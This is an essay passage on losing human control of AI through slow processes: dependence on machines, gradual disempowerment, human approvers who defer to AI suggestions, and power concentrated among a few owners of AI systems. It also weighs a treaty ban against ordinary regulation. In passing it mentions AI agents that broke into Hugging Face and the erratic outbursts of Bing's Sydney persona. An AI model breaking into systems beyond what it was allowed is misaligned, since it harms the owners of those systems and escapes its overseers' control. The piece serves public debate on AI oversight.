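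Binding laws are arriving slowly. The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. New York's law on advanced models, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported. The request may be sincere, and the rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

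Washington announced on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments don't yet use the same name for the talks, which are the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to the Americans, according to Axios, and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in China's statement. Small agreements like this can come before larger ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, a few months after Kennedy's gloomy forecast, then agreed to ban most nuclear tests that August and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. However, they had come close to war over Cuba in 1962, and nothing comparable has yet frightened the United States and China about AI.

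### A ban or ordinary regulation

In the magazine *Persuasion*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international ban on superintelligence. A reply in the same magazine argues that a ban would be unrealistic and ineffective, and recommends regulating AI as governments regulated railways, aviation and nuclear energy. Governments would set clear standards, and independent experts would monitor and test the more powerful systems and approve them before use.

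One objection to banning AI by treaty is that it might prevent people from developing tools they need. The same AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, or help people respond to an asteroid or a failing power grid. This is a real drawback, but its size depends on what the treaty bans. Existing systems already help with vaccines, and a treaty could allow them while forbidding much more capable ones.

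The reply is stronger when it says that intelligence isn't a single measurable quantity. Inspectors can't measure superintelligence the way they weigh uranium, so a treaty would have to limit something countable, most likely the computing power used to train a model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a company could train an equally capable model after five years with 1/243 of the computing power (3⁵ = 243), and the limit would have to fall by the same factor to keep blocking that model. The estimate is very uncertain, and a limit on computing power might itself slow the research that makes software efficient. Still, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast. A limit on computing power would work better for delaying a technology than for preventing it permanently.

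Ordinary regulation has a different gap, because it would not cover AI systems that companies use only internally. Aviation authorities approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. A similar rule for AI would apply when a company wanted to sell a model, so it would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were not for sale. To cover such systems, a regulator would need the power to approve or reject them before companies used them internally, and perhaps before they finished training them. A regulator with that power could stop a company from building superintelligence, which is most of what Miotti wants, at least within one country. Either plan would also need inspectors with a legal right to enter a data centre and find out what is running there, which a voluntary accord can't give them.

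## Losing control without a takeover: dependence and concentrated power

Off switches and inspectors protect people from machines that disobey, but they are less useful against gradual disempowerment, in which people come to depend on machines that follow instructions. Kaczynski described this dependence in a passage that Joy reprinted. Someone who rejects most of the singularity argument can still worry about such dependence.

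### Decisions nobody can check

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Many users believed it could empathise with them. This startled him, and he became a critic of people's growing dependence on computers.

*On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) compared Mathlab, an applied mathematics program, with huge programs that governments and armed forces relied on. Mathlab rested on an explicit theory, so a user who doubted an answer could look for the mistake in the mathematics. Teams had patched the huge programs together until they worked, and some of these programs selected targets in Vietnam. An officer who doubted one of those targets had no theory to check it against. Today's AI systems, which learn from training, are closer to the patched-together programs than to Mathlab.

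*What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on Weizenbaum, uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that played Garry Kasparov. People can know how it works without knowing why it made a particular move. This hardly matters in chess, because the rest of the game shows whether the move was good, but no later result shows whether a court was right to send someone to prison.

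In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should keep some decisions for themselves even if computers would get them right. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but said they "ought not be given such tasks". He repeated in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that he saw no way to put a bound on machine intelligence, but he thought it would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer can't grow up as a person does.

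McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" people too, and that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. Researchers could test that second claim by asking patients. If patients recovered and didn't see themselves as objects, McCarthy would be more convincing. Weizenbaum's objection is stronger for courts, where part of the purpose is to have a person take responsibility for the sentence.

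He also noticed that a society can come to need a machine it once did without. Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes his remark that a computer can become so enmeshed in an organisation that nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He thought that post-war America could have survived without computers, but that government and business rebuilt themselves around computers so eagerly that the country soon depended on them. A bank that gave up paper ledgers fifty years ago can't go back to them tomorrow, because nobody who works there has ever kept one.

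Lanier doubted that anyone could write intelligent software, but he described another way people could give in to software. He pointed out that when a computer passes the Turing test, the person judging it might have become more like a computer, whereas Turing assumed that the computer had become more like a person. His example was Americans who borrowed money they didn't need because credit-rating programs favoured people with a record of loans. He thought they were making themselves stupid to make the software seem smart.

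The borrowers had a reason to act as they did, since a good credit rating makes a mortgage cheaper, and people have always dressed up to impress bank managers. But a customer can argue with a bank manager, who may see that a rule makes no sense in her case. The program uses only the information its designers included, so the customer has to change instead. If people have rearranged their lives to suit a machine, its success is poor evidence that it does the job well.

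### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence fades, and people's deliberate influence then weakens too, since a strike only hurts an employer who needs workers.

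English history gives the argument some support. The plague of 1348–49 killed a third or more of the population. Over the following decades the surviving labourers earned much more because landowners needed them, even though they had no votes and Parliament passed laws to hold wages down.

About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A worker can buy coffee because she earns money, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because she can pay. If firms that rely on AI undercut firms that employ people, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. People would also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would speed up the change.

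Workers could lose influence while getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 12, workers would earn twice as much as before but have a fifth of their former share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that wages can rise while labour's share falls, and warns of political danger if workers own little capital. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines take over the last tasks. People might then struggle to afford land and energy that AI-run firms also want. The model assumes that machines eventually take every task, unlike the simulations by Jones and Tonetti in which workers did well.

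Culture has so far needed people to spread it. A belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear, because their community lost out to others. AI systems can also write and recommend content, so a harmful idea could spread even if the people who held it did badly. An early example is Sydney, an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which produce the same character with a little prompting.

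Sydney did little harm, and culture is the weakest of the three cases. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, replies that people will decide which culture sells as long as they have the money, and that they will copy those who visibly flourish. But they may be slow to do so. Cigarettes stayed fashionable for decades while killing people, partly because tobacco companies spent heavily on advertising and lobbying.

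States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator has to keep his soldiers loyal, since they can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government could do without this cooperation if AI systems earned its revenue, ran its offices and guarded its palaces. The nearest real example is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government, so their example supports a prediction of lost control better than one of lost income. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also makes the comparison with rentier states, but wrongly claims that most citizens of countries such as these two live in abject poverty.

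Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, so oil money alone doesn't determine whether a country stays democratic. But Norway was already a stable democracy by then, and it still taxes its workers heavily, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing its workers.

Kulveit and colleagues think one institution can't simply be used to fix another's problems. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. *Token Taxes* therefore recommends that governments pass such taxes early, before they lose the incentive to do so.

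### Owners, voters and strikers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that all humans would lose power. If people stop earning wages, income still goes to the people who own the machines. Competition doesn't force these owners to give property to AI systems, because they can compete just as well by having the systems earn money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Presidents and company heads with truthful AI advisers would also see their own loss of power coming. The notes' rough guess is that a few people taking nearly all power, or AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe, is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI with the right goals.

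This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it offers most people little comfort. The richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

People without shares might still have votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company for AI agents, replies that people will go on electing representatives and regulating AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. Pensioners are evidence for this, since they do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies look after them fairly well, partly because so many of them vote. However, workers pay for their pensions, and no democracy has ever consisted almost entirely of pensioners. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep their votes while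 real power moved elsewhere, because each decision that bypasses them leaves them less able to judge the next.

People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that pushes the other way, as if people would just watch. He points to the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also argues that the skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better at organising than earlier workers were, and that Europe, China and the United States will probably take different paths. He thinks serious social conflict could come before the machines are very advanced, so he isn't predicting a happy ending.

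The writers had bargaining power because the studios needed scripts. If a studio could get equally good scripts from a machine, a strike would cost it nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can deal with these problems as they emerge, since slow change gives them time to understand it. That works only if people act while others still need them, which may be before most of them feel much urgency.

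### When an approver has control

A common safeguard is to have a person approve what an AI system proposes. Its weakness is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors, following bad advice and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

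The safety report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they thought well of AI.

Experts also defer too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with a language model's help. But when a doctor was initially right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only about 65 per cent of the time. The results depended heavily on whether the model cited a source that supported its advice.

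| Situation | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong, model was right: doctor took the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right, model was wrong: doctor resisted the advice | 92% | 35% |

Citations made the doctors more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice. The experiment was small, but *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study with a similar result. In that study, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

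The 46 doctors did better with the model than without it, so following its advice was often sensible. But an approver is useful as a safeguard only when the machine is wrong. Suppose a loan officer reviews 200 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than two and a half minutes for each, and four of them are wrong. If she approves all 200, she is right 98 per cent of the time but exercises no control, because all four errors go through.

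*The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a September 2026 opinion column in The Indian Express, observes that someone who can't understand a system's reasoning, test its conclusions or step in quickly enough may be legally responsible but have little real control. The loan officer has real control if she can find out things the system didn't show her, for instance by phoning the applicant, has time to do so, and can say no without risking her job. Her bank could test this by slipping in bad applications and counting how many she stops. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by adding images of weapons to the scans.

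According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it, and explanations help if they make the advice easy to check. But deciding first takes time, which the bank hoped to save. If most future work consists of supervising AI, as Narayanan expects, people's control over it will depend heavily on whether employers pay for that time.

People can sometimes hand over a decision and keep control of it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI with the right goals could give people more effective control, because it would be better at getting them what they want than they are themselves. A client who hires a good lawyer gains in this way, but she can also judge the result, get a second opinion and dismiss him. If every lawyer used the same system and nobody could argue a case without it, she would lose most of those options.

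### Who chooses the direction

Perfect supervision of machines would not determine whose instructions they follow. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that a technology can usually develop in several directions, and that people with power and a persuasive vision choose the direction for everyone else. In their view, most people benefit only if they have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

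One of their examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal at sea level, without locks. In 1879 he persuaded a congress in Paris to back the same design for Panama, although some engineers warned that it wouldn't work there. The workers had no say in the design, and about 20,000 of them died, mostly of disease. The company collapsed, ruining many small investors.

People with power also decide who may use a technology that works. In 1191 a clergyman named Herbert built a windmill near Bury St Edmunds, and the local abbot, who had mills of his own, made him take it down.

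Acemoglu and Johnson argue that British workers gained little from the first decades of industrialisation and much more later, once they had unions and votes. Historians dispute how little workers gained at first, and better machines probably contributed to the later gains. For AI, Acemoglu and Johnson care most about the choice between machines that replace workers and machines that make workers more useful. That choice is now largely made by a few companies, with money from investors who would profit from lower wage bills. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick argues that AI could gradually corrode democracy by concentrating capital, even if it works as intended and makes people better off.

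### Twelve owners

*Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what would happen if AI reliably did what its operators wanted. In a hypothetical country where it does, twelve people own all the important AI systems, which do nearly all the work, stop on command and never deceive their owners. Everyone else receives a comfortable income. The country still holds elections, but the twelve provide the government's revenue and own the machines that serve as its police. One owner decides to take a valley's water to cool a data centre. The residents object, but they can't strike because nobody employs them, and their lawyer is a program that belongs to the same owner.

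| What "humans keep control" might mean | Is it true in this country? |
|---|---|
| Humans, and not machines, decide what happens | Yes |
| Somebody can see what each system does, correct it and stop it | Yes, its owner can |
| People can correct or stop the systems that affect them | No, except for the twelve |
| Society can decide whether, how fast and for what to use AI | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that control will lie mainly with "people and organizations" would be correct here, and the singularity argument's conclusion that machines will decide would be false. Yet the people in the valley are no better off than if a machine had taken their water on its own initiative. Twelve people still have oversight, but society has lost collective steering. Humans keep control only in the sense that some humans do, so the claim that they keep it is false reassurance for everyone else.

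Even if most people have never had much say, voters in a democracy today have some control. A majority can't get a particular data centre closed next week, because laws and courts protect its owner, but they can elect a government that changes the law, and the owner then has to obey. The people of the imaginary country would also have a share in control if their votes could stop the pipeline against the owner's wishes. They wouldn't need jobs for that, but they would need police who enforced the decision, and in this country the police belong to the owners.
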